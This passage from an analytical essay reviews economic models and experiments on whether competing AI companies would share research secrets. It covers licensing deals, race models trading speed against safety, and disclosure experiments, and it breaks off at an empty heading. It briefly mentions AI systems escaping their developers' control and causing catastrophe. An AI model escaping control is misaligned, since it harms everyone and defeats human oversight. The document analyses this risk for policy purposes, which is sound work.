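Other models give different answers because they change what the leader gets from sharing. Song and Zhao contrast their result with one by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, in which a finding becomes more valuable the longer a researcher works on it. Researchers then do the reverse, holding a new finding back until it has matured unless a rival publishes first. An AI company might similarly want to try a promising method in a large training run before telling anyone. But the researchers in that model are racing to publish first, whereas a company can profit from a mature method without ever publishing it.

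Credit can be enough to make scientists share throughout a race. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) describes a model by Heesen in which researchers compete for credit over several stages. If the race is symmetrical in certain ways, publishing every partial result is the only equilibrium. This fits academic AI research reasonably well, and it may explain why researchers at companies often want to publish more than their employers allow. The model is less useful for predicting what a company with a clear lead will do, because the competitors are no longer in similar positions and the final prize is worth far more than the credit.

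Bergstrom and colleagues warn that sharing partial results can delay the solution to a problem when scientists can choose whether to enter the race. Sharing speeds up the solution if everyone has to take part. But if participation is voluntary, some scientists who would have stayed until the end if only the full solution counted may leave once others have published the easy stages. A rule that made AI companies publish each advance might likewise discourage one of them from starting a long and expensive line of research.

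Competitors may also share because they expect something back. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein modelled a conversation between two rivals, like those that engineers from competing Silicon Valley firms often have. One tells the other an idea, the other may think of an improvement, and they take turns until one has no more ideas. Each must hear the other's latest idea to produce the next. They will keep talking as long as p × b is at least θ, where p is the chance that the listener thinks of an improvement, b is the value of each new idea as a fraction of the one before, and θ is the share of customers they compete for. If p is 0.5 and b is 0.95, they can compete for up to 47.5 per cent of their customers and still gain by being honest.

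Stein also shows that the rivals would never share their ideas honestly if they could think of new ones just as well without hearing each other's. Automated research could push AI companies towards that situation, because a leader whose own agents are likely to find the next improvement has little reason to share the last one with a competitor.

The model gives a fairly direct reason to think a large lead discourages sharing. Suppose two rivals have finished talking and one of them considers approaching a third firm. It would have to hand over everything it had learned in the hope of getting one more idea. The more it knows, the more it gives away, while the likely return hardly changes. With the same values of p and b, and each firm competing with its neighbour for 10 per cent of its customers, the firm would start the new conversation if it had six ideas or fewer, but not if it had seven.

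A leader may even reveal findings to discourage its rivals. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that can show a promising intermediate result to a follower. This helps the follower, but it also shows that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit. Gill suggests Boeing as a possible example. In December 2002 it announced a new airliner, more than five years before the planned entry into service, and then released technical details in stages. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) applies similar reasoning to leaders that announce pending patent applications.

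When competition is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader in Gill's model reveals fairly promising results but keeps very good ones secret, unless the follower could learn very little from them. The leader hides more when the follower could learn more. If development is cheap enough that the follower would continue anyway, and competition is not too strong, the leader reveals nothing. AI companies can discourage competitors by publishing a model's test scores, which give away much less than the training method. Deterrence is therefore a better explanation for why companies announce products than for why they would share algorithmic secrets.

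### Paying the leader

A leader that is paid to share its findings can be better off doing so, even if it loses its advantage. Suppose three companies have 60, 25 and 15 per cent chances of winning a prize worth 100. If they pool their research, they duplicate less work and the prize becomes worth 120.

| Company | Expected winnings alone | Equal split of 120 | A split that suits everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
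| Leader | 60 | 40 | 72 |
| Second | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Third | 15 | 40 | 18 |

The leader would refuse an equal split, which gives it 40 instead of 60. Shares of 72, 30 and 18 would give each company a fifth more than it expects alone. Other splits would also work, and the leader could demand up to 80 before one of the others did better by leaving. But if pooling reduced the total to 90, perhaps because the teams worked badly together, no split could satisfy all three, since they expect a total of 100 without a deal.

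Now suppose the leader's chance rises to 90 per cent and the others' fall to 7 and 3. The leader now needs at least 90 to take part, 50 per cent more than before. If pooling still produces 120, shares of 108, 8.4 and 3.6 would again make everyone a fifth better off. A bigger lead therefore increases the amount the leader must receive to share its findings, but does not necessarily prevent sharing.

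The split also affects how hard people work afterwards. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, studies researchers working on a project that may turn out to be impossible. If researchers gain too much from someone else's breakthrough, they leave the work to others and give up too easily, but if they lose too much from it, they keep going on hopeless projects for fear that somebody else will succeed. Equal shares and winner-takes-all are therefore both inefficient, and the best contract pays the losers something, but not the same as the discoverer. Wu assumes that all researchers get equal returns from their effort, and notes that this simple contract fails otherwise. A pool of strong and weak AI companies would probably need a more complicated one.

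d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (2000), in *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, show where the extra value can come from. In their model two firms race for an invention, and one knows more than the other. If the leader shares its knowledge, the follower works faster, so the invention tends to arrive sooner. The follower agrees to pay the leader part of the prize if it wins. The total value is highest when the leader shares everything, and the right licence fee can make it willing to do so.

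Suppose the invention is worth 100, the leader working alone would take about 3.3 years on average and the follower ten, and money loses about 10 per cent of its value for each year of delay. Under the formula from d'Aspremont and colleagues, the leader expects 60 and the follower 20. The total is 80 rather than 100 because they have to wait for the invention. If the leader shares everything, the total rises to about 86, and each firm expects about 43 before any fee. Both would then be better off than without sharing if the follower promised to pay the leader between about 40 and 53 per cent of the prize should the follower win.

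The gain from sharing shrinks if research becomes much faster. If both firms in this example were ten times faster, their total would be 97.6 without sharing and 98.4 with it, because the invention would arrive very soon either way. With so little to gain, a small dispute over terms could prevent a deal. Sharing would matter more if a Chinese laboratory were also in the race. If that laboratory worked at the same speed as the follower, sharing would raise the two firms' total from about 78 to 85 by improving their chance of beating it. American companies in an intelligence explosion might therefore gain much more from sharing when it helps them beat an outside competitor than when it only helps them finish slightly sooner.

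Sharing can also reduce the companies' combined profits, because they may have to compete as sellers afterwards. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) models a leader that can sell its research to a rival one step at a time. The firms agree to a sale only if it raises their joint profits. Once the leader has finished all its research, this requires the combined profits of two competing firms, plus the research costs the follower saves, to exceed a monopolist's profit.

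Suppose a monopolist would earn 10 a year, two competitors would earn 3 each, and the follower spends 0.5 a year on research. Once the leader has finished, selling its findings would cut the firms' combined profits from 10 to 6 a year and save only 0.5 in research, so no licence fee could make both better off. When the leader has finished only one of two steps, the follower might still overtake it. The firms would share at that stage, given the research speed and interest rate in Erkal and Minehart's illustration, but not if monopoly profits doubled to 20.

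In Erkal and Minehart's model, larger monopoly profits or faster research never increase sharing and often reduce it, as long as the follower would stay in the race either way. A longer lead can also prevent sharing. In one equilibrium, the leader sells a research step to a follower that is one step behind but not to one that is two steps behind. Selling in the second case would give up more monopoly profit, leaving no joint gain from the deal and so no price that both firms would accept.

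The most extreme case is an innovation so large that it gives its owner a monopoly. Bhattacharya, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2012), in *Cooperation in R&D*, point out that the owner has no incentive to license it to competitors, since it can earn the entire monopoly profit alone. A company whose AI could outperform everybody else's at nearly everything might be in that position. If going it alone risked catastrophe, a possibility these models leave out, the company could still have a reason to make a deal.

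Erkal and Minehart also find that if the firms expect to share the finished result anyway, neither can hope for a monopoly, so they gain by sharing every earlier step as well. A government might therefore get more cooperation during the research by credibly guaranteeing in advance that several companies would have access to the final system.

Payment may matter less if each company knows something useful that the others do not. *Knowledge as a public good*, by d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, extends this kind of payment scheme to ventures in which no single firm knows the most. That may describe the leading American AI companies better than a simple ranking does. They could swap methods and pay cash for any difference in value, though they might take a long time to agree on whose methods were worth more.

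Economic theory suggests that a lead weakens a company's incentive to share its findings for free, but not that a leader will always refuse to share. A leader will share for payment if the companies expect to make more in total by pooling their findings than by working separately, and if they can agree on how to divide the total. An intelligence explosion would make both conditions harder to meet.

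### Promises that nobody can enforce

The leader usually has to hand over its secrets before it receives all of its money. d'Aspremont and colleagues assume that a court can later establish what the leader disclosed and make the follower pay. In the three-company example, suppose pooling makes the companies equally likely to win the prize of 120. Each then expects 40 from the prize, and the leader reaches 72 only if the others pay it a total of 32 on average. If it expects to collect only half of that 32, the deal is worth 56 and it does better alone.

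Ordinary licensing deals face the same risk, but a company that had won an intelligence explosion might be unusually hard to sue. It could be richer than the companies it owed, and the government might depend on its systems. Even if a court ruled correctly, the case could take years, and by then the payment might matter much less than the advantage the winner had gained by withholding it.

Payment in advance would avoid much of this problem. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991) models firms that each learn privately how much they know and then decide how much to reveal. The leader can collect licence fees from later profits and an entry fee from every firm that wants to use its knowledge. The paper shows that the leader will always share everything if it can set the entry fee and limit the number of competitors.

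Without entry fees, a leader may not share everything it knows when superior knowledge is rare and valuable, as it seems to be in frontier AI research. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain that the leader could reveal slightly more than everybody else, qualify for the leader's fees and keep its best findings for itself. Contracts that pay only out of future profits are therefore least reliable when the leader's findings would help the others most.

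Followers may be unable to afford entry fees, because a method that might decide who controls the world's most capable AI could be worth more than a weaker company can raise. The company could offer shares instead of cash, or the government could pay, but the buyer would then bear the risk that the method became obsolete within weeks. Showing that a mutually acceptable price exists does not settle how such schemes might work in practice.

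The buyer also has to worry that the leader will sell the same secret to somebody else. *Knowledge Disclosure, Patents, and Optimal Organization of Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Guriev) considers knowledge that a buyer cannot verify in court. In a private sale, the seller needs a stake in the buyer's later revenue, which gives it a reason not to help the buyer's competitor. Companies that have exchanged secrets can also threaten to publish each other's if one of them breaks the agreement. The threat is strongest when other firms are ready to use the published secrets. In AI those firms would include Chinese developers, so an American government would probably try to stop companies from carrying out the threat.

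### Power that money cannot replace

In the three-company example, everyone wants a prize they can convert into money and divide. A company might also want to be the one that controls the most powerful AI, because it wants the power or distrusts whoever would otherwise have it.

Suppose the leader values control at 100, in addition to the money, and the other two care only about money. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of gaining control alone but only a one-in-three chance in the pool, so it would need about 87 in money to be no worse off for joining. Pooling increases the total money from 100 to 120, but the other two will not accept less than 40 between them. That leaves at most 80 for the leader, so no deal is possible.

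If the other companies valued control just as highly, they would give up some money for a better chance of it, and a deal might still be possible. The hardest case is therefore a leader that thinks its rivals are reckless and would not trust them with such a system at any realistic price. One AI company could plausibly take this view of another, given that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor. Shared control might work where payment failed, for example if several companies had votes on how to use a common system. They would then be negotiating over who could make which decisions, a question that licensing models barely address.

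### Leaders that overstate their lead

Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that a firm can hide knowledge but cannot pretend to have more than it does, because others can check whatever it reveals. d'Aspremont and colleagues use the same assumption to show that a follower can persuade the leader to disclose everything, even if the follower has no idea how much the leader knows, and pay no more than the leader needs to break even. The follower does this by offering a suitable schedule of fees, which rise with the amount of knowledge the leader hands over. The leader earns nothing extra by claiming knowledge it cannot show, and it receives a lower fee if it holds some back.

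This works less well if the buyer cannot tell whether a method works. Some methods work only at large scale or with the seller's own code and data. A buyer that tried such a method and failed would not know whether the seller had lied or the buyer's engineers had made a mistake. An honest leader could then have trouble getting paid, and would have less reason to share.

A leader can also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. In the example with a pooled prize of 120, it might claim an 85 per cent chance of winning and demand at least 85. That would leave at most 35 for the other two, who together expect 40 without a deal. If the leader stuck to its demand, they would reject a deal that could have made all three better off. The others would struggle to check the claim because it would rest partly on systems the leader had not released.

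The companies can fail to agree even if they are all honest. If the three sincerely put their chances at 70, 40 and 30 per cent, they expect 140 between them, and no division of 120 will satisfy all three. Founders and researchers who have staked their careers on winning are likely to overestimate their chances, and each company sees its own unreleased work but not its rivals'. Independent measurements of each company's internal progress, like those Chan and colleagues want companies to report, would make it easier to agree on a price.

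## Models of AI races in which all companies bear the danger

In the licensing models, a company can at worst lose money or control to a rival. Many AI researchers also fear that an AI system could escape its developers' control and harm everyone, including the company that built it. If faster research makes this more likely, every company has some reason to slow down, and sharing secrets can strengthen or weaken that reason.

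### Racing by cutting safety

Later models of dangerous AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

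If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the risk rises to 80 per cent. A leader that gave its secrets to a rival would therefore choose a lower safety level if enmity stayed the same. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend sharing technology as a way to build trust. In this example, sharing that cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 would make the race safer only if it also cut enmity to less than a third of its old level.

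The model also suggests that teams are safer when they know less about capabilities. Suppose two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5. The formulas give a 25 per cent risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 50 per cent if each knows only its own, and 52 per cent if each knows both. This seems to count against making companies report their progress, but teams in the model choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to what a rival does. Transparency tends to look better in models that allow a response.

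### A race in which companies choose their speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) holds safety effort fixed and lets companies choose how fast to go. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

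Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of progress, and AI's own contribution makes research ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If a company spends half its compute on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale is covered in the last three months or so.

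The hazard comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a more capable one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 per cent. A slower company therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, but spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the extra exposure.

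In this model, a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys them all. If they survive, each keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

| What drives the companies | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
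|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises the companies' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan gives all these figures except the 37 months, which follows from the model's formula for arrival dates. Even a research share of 0.06 per cent would eventually amount to a lot of research, because compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months.

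These numbers are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. Gan therefore assumed how fast companies race, and used the model to calculate how much a common rule would slow them.

More safety research reduces the risk much less on its own than with a common rule on speed. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, racing companies would raise their capability research to 75 per cent and the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

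### Why the companies go so fast

Gan compares the value a company loses with each additional month of delay to the danger that month removes. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month if it lowers their total hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least 0.0025, which is the value they lose by waiting a month for their rewards.

A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. It ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two companies, which triples the requirement from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 arises because a company that delays alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

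The share of the risk due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 per cent. If each company first takes full account of the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the 69 points. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the companies' disregard for harm multiply each other's effects. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it could do gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

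If developing AI at full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, competition accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. Whether competition is the main cause of the danger therefore depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had said in a petition that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one company cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement under a common rule. A government that took over one company and slowed it down might get a similarly modest result. Safety audits that do not limit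 speed, like those in the September 2026 White House pledge, do not slow the race in this model.

### What happens if everyone publishes

Gan finds that publication could replace the common rule if each company published every capability finding immediately, so that all three always worked from the same frontier.

The contest disappears because a company that does more research advances its rivals by the same amount, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.

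Publication also makes each company take full account of the danger. Without it, a company that sped up kept all the time it saved while ignoring two-thirds of the harm it risked. With a shared frontier, one company's extra research brings the common arrival date forward by a third as much, and adds a third as much to the common hazard, as if all three had done the same. Suppose a small increase in everyone's research would save τ months and add H′ to the total hazard, and each month saved is worth r. If one company alone makes that increase, its payoff changes in proportion to (rτ − H′)/3. Dividing by three doesn't change where this reaches zero, so the company stops speeding up when rτ equals H′, as it would under the common rule.

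The companies therefore slow down without any rule requiring it. Average research falls to 0.06 per cent of compute, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 per cent. In Gan's model, compulsory sharing does destroy the incentive to do research, as its critics often warn. But the slowdown also makes the takeoff safer, because the 51 extra months give safety research time to catch up.

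This would disappoint a government that wanted to pool secrets to go faster. The model leaves out the benefit of companies no longer duplicating each other's work, so three companies that publish everything advance no faster in it than one company with the same research share. Adding that benefit would not change the pace the companies chose, since they could reach the same pace with less compute. But the safety gain depends on who sets the pace after the secrets are shared. If the government also ordered the companies to keep spending half their compute on research, the takeoff would probably be faster and more dangerous than if they had kept their secrets.

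### When publication might not slow the race

Gan describes the result as an ideal case. If companies can delay publishing, each keeps a head start during the delay, and some of the competition returns. A company that keeps some research private also has a reason to speed up again. Tacit knowledge would probably slow rivals much as a publication delay does.

Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for the United States. Gan leaves them out of the model but notes that they could read whatever American companies published. A Chinese company that published nothing would gain its competitors' methods just as those competitors slowed down. Sharing research among American companies alone would avoid this only if the government could keep the findings from leaking abroad.

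The model also ignores revenue from customers during the takeoff. A company could sell the compute it uses for research, so doing research costs it revenue. If it had to bear that cost alone while sharing the results with two rivals, it might do even less research than the common rule would require. Some of the resulting delay would be a loss with no matching gain in safety.

The most important assumption is that time spent on safety research makes later systems safer. If it did not, slowing down would only expose the companies to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them. Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up at a steady pace, regardless of the amount of compute or the capability of the models. If learning sped up as compute grew, later months would add more knowledge, and waiting could achieve more than it does in Gan's model. But if safety researchers could learn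 little from a system until it existed, a long delay at an earlier stage might achieve less.

Gan's way of setting the strength of the contest fails for very short takeoffs. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength makes companies choose the 50 per cent research share that Gan assumes. The same 75 per cent risk is then concentrated in fewer months, so a company can reduce its exposure by getting through the dangerous period faster. When Gan keeps the original contest and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, companies put 95 per cent of their compute into research and finish in 9.4 months, with a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would still cut the risk to 7.9 per cent, so there is still a case for slowing down.

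The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for catastrophe, although those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff. Companies in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot react when a rival pulls ahead.

### How acceleration changes a lead

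Gan's calibration can also show how a lead grows during an intelligence explosion. The capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. On the 18-month path, Gan's equations give its value after t months as:

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / 1.828]

The term 2^(t/12) appears because growing compute doubles a company's research capacity every year. The logarithm and the 0.9 come from the tenfold rise in research productivity. The number 1.828 is 2^(18/12) − 1, which makes F equal 1 at month 18.

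Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path three months later. At month 6 the leader has reached F(6) = 0.099 and the follower F(3) = 0.042, a gap of about 0.06. At month 18 the leader has reached 1 and the follower F(15) = 0.493, a gap of about 0.51. The gap in capability has grown about ninefold, although the follower is still three months behind.

| Month | Leader | Follower three months behind | Gap | Gap if the follower has equal compute |
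|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The fourth column assumes that the follower's compute is also three months behind. In the last column, the follower starts the takeoff three months late but has as much compute as the leader at each date. Its lag would then shrink to about 1.1 months by the finish, even though the gap in capability grows for most of the takeoff. The size of that gap also depends on how Gan defines the index, since a system that scores 0.5 is not necessarily half as useful as one that scores 1.

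A rule that allowed a three-month delay before publication could work reasonably well early in a takeoff but badly near the end, when the leader would also have far more to lose by sharing. Gan's contest may understate the temptation not to share, since a three-month lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 39 per cent. If a lead of half the capability scale were worth much more than that, companies would race harder. Doubling the strength of the contest raises research to 95 per cent of compute and the risk to 81 per cent.

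### Restraint when progress is hidden

Companies may be able to restrain each other without a common rule if they can see what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and becomes more likely the further the firm goes beyond it.

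If the hazard is low, the firms cannot keep to the safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If the hazard is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a safe pace. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. This middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress, α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half a firm's maximum speed, the range is 0.5 to 1.

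Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose a rival sees a new model only when the developer releases it, six months after building it. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, a firm that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can sustain restraint only if the lag before rivals see a new model is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard beyond the threshold, raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag that allows restraint about seven times as long. If the hazard is below the lower boundary, no lag is short enough. Racing remains a possible outcome at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

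These firms need to know how far their rivals have got, and they could learn this without seeing the rivals' methods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide this information. A government might therefore get some of the benefit of Gan's publication rule while letting companies keep their algorithmic secrets. The protection would be weaker than under Gan's rule, because there would still be a prize for winning and only the threat of a renewed race would hold the firms back.

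Detection matters even more if a firm cannot restart after stopping. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops remains exposed to danger until its rival notices and stops too. If detection takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm also has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival will probably never stop. When firms have moderate trust in each other, faster detection can at first make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop.

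*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that shared danger does not discourage racing at all. The risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. This makes sense if a company expects the same danger whether it or a rival goes first, because waiting would not make it any safer. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, a company can reduce the danger by holding back, so the risk does not cancel out.

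### How many companies are racing

Merging companies or pooling their work would also change the number of competitors. In Gan's model, two companies put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 per cent and four put in 95 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. With each additional company, there is another rival to take the prize from, and each company bears a smaller share of the total harm it risks causing.

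These figures assume that each new company brings its own compute, but the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If each company added a fixed amount of danger instead, each might slow down as others joined. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five companies.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the danger increases. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it had dropped out, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

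More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. A government that gave companies more compute as a reward for joining a pooled project would therefore do better to reduce the number of competitors first.

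Polborn (2025) had earlier found nearly the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, the most reckless competitor determines the danger for everyone, and each competitor's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to all the others. With many competitors, a small increase in recklessness does little to improve anyone's chances. Recklessness is greatest with two competitors, provided that every competitor values winning less than it fears a catastrophe.

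If the United States combined its companies into a national project and China did the same, two competitors would remain. In Gan's model, that race would be safer than one among three or four, but in Polborn's it could be the most dangerous arrangement.

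## Experiments and statistical studies of sharing and secrecy

Economic models use assumptions about what companies want to predict how they would respond to sharing. Researchers have also studied actual behaviour, in experiments and in past cases where a government opened or closed access to inventions. People who gained access usually did more follow-up work. The effect on the inventions' owners varies more, and seems to depend a good deal on whether they expect to lose their next discovery too.

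### A treasure hunt in the laboratory

A common argument for patents and trade secrets is that people search harder if they can keep what they find. Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested this with a computer game for groups of four. The players searched a board of hexagons, 5 per cent of which hid treasure in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 and stood for a breakthrough. The other two were worth 80 each and stood for the easier discoveries that follow. In each round, players learned what a search would cost them, between 5 and 35, and chose whether to search.

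In 15 of the groups, whoever found the first treasure in a cluster had the sole right to search around it. In another 15, anyone could search there. All players saw each other's successes but not failures.

Lampert and colleagues calculated that fully informed players would look for first treasures about 20 per cent more often if they could protect them. The real players looked for them in 60 per cent of rounds with protection and 53 per cent without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sharing had a clearer effect on the follow-up treasures, which players looked for 90 per cent of the time without protection and 78 per cent with it.

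The players seem to have cared more about how often they would win than about how much. When Lampert and colleagues cut the value of a first treasure from 320 to 260 in a one-player version of the game, people searched about as often as before. A company planning billions of dollars of research is probably more sensitive to the size of the prize than someone playing for small sums, so the experiment may understate how much protection matters to companies.

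Openness also wasted effort. Without protection, several players would rush to the same cluster, so they needed 8.4 searches to find each treasure, compared with about 7 with protection. This casts some doubt on the claim that pooling would stop AI companies from duplicating each other's work. Lampert and colleagues suggest that inventors could avoid the waste by sharing their failures, perhaps through a market for failed research. A pooled AI project might need a common log of failed experiments, or a manager who gave each team a different problem.

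The game's main weakness is that searching took no skill and a player who saw where a treasure was could use the information immediately. Lampert and colleagues cite four earlier experiments with more realistic tasks. Protection reduced both the number and the quality of innovations in two of them, a simulation of research and development and a word game, and made little or no difference in the other two.

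### An open and a closed programming contest

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment closer to AI research, in which participants wrote code that others could copy. The 733 participants were mathematicians, programmers and scientists recruited through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. They had two weeks to write an algorithm for Harvard Medical School that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately.

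Boudreau and Lakhani divided them at random into three groups. People in the closed group could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

| Outcome | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 | 244 |
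| People who submitted something | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

People in the open group put in less effort. Fewer of them took part, and those who did made an average of three submissions each, against seven in the closed group. Some may have held submissions back to avoid helping their competitors, so working hours are a better measure of effort. Among participants who answered a survey, those in the open group reported working 10 hours and those in the closed group 14.

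Even so, the open group produced by far the best algorithm. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 had looked at other people's code, and they read an average of 34 solutions each. They soon settled on a few promising approaches and improved them together, while the closed group spent much of its time on approaches that never scored well. More than 40 people in the open group read other people's code but submitted nothing. Some were probably curious, but others may have seen how good the competition was and given up.

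The main weakness is that Boudreau and Lakhani ran each kind of contest only once, so a single exceptional programmer could account for much of the gap between 71 and 100. The fall in effort is more convincing, because it reflects separate decisions by many people, but openness may not have caused all of it. Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. The closed group's money all went to the five best solutions, while half of the open group's went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used, so first place there was worth only half as much.

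Boudreau and Lakhani warn that open contests will not always produce better results. In the contest they studied, everyone could see from the scores whose code to copy. If the best approach looks poor at first, people who share early may all settle on a worse one. AI research carries some of this risk, because a method that looks poor on a small model may still work well on a large one.

The third group's results suggest a compromise in which companies would work separately for a while and then share. That group tried almost as many approaches as the closed one and had the highest median score, though its best algorithm scored well below the open group's.

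### Competitors who could choose whether to share

Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, studied voluntary sharing in an experiment based on Stein's model of a conversation between rivals. One hundred students at the University of Texas at Dallas played fund managers who exchanged investment ideas while competing for clients. A computer decided whether each player had a new idea. The chance was either 50 or 90 per cent, and both players knew which. A player with an idea could pass it on, or keep it and end the exchange slightly ahead.

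In the experiment, players with a 90 per cent chance of new ideas shared their first idea 89 per cent of the time when their rival had the same chance, but 63 per cent of the time when their rival's chance was 50 per cent. This fits the prediction that a leader has less reason to share with a weak follower, although most leaders still shared.

A player was also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to share if a rival's chance of having a new idea rose by ten points, and 5.6 points more likely if the player thought the rival ten points more likely to share in return. The second figure is harder to interpret because the experimenters set the players' abilities, but the players formed their own expectations about sharing, and generous people may expect others to be generous.

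Players whose earlier partners had kept an idea from them were about eight percentage points less likely to share with a new partner. If AI companies behaved similarly, one company cheating in a voluntary exchange could make the others less willing to join the next one.

The experiment could not show whether sharing affects effort, variety or quality, because a computer supplied the ideas. Ganglmair and colleagues also tested each pairing of abilities in only one session, so some of the differences between pairings may reflect who happened to take part.

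### American firms that gained German patents

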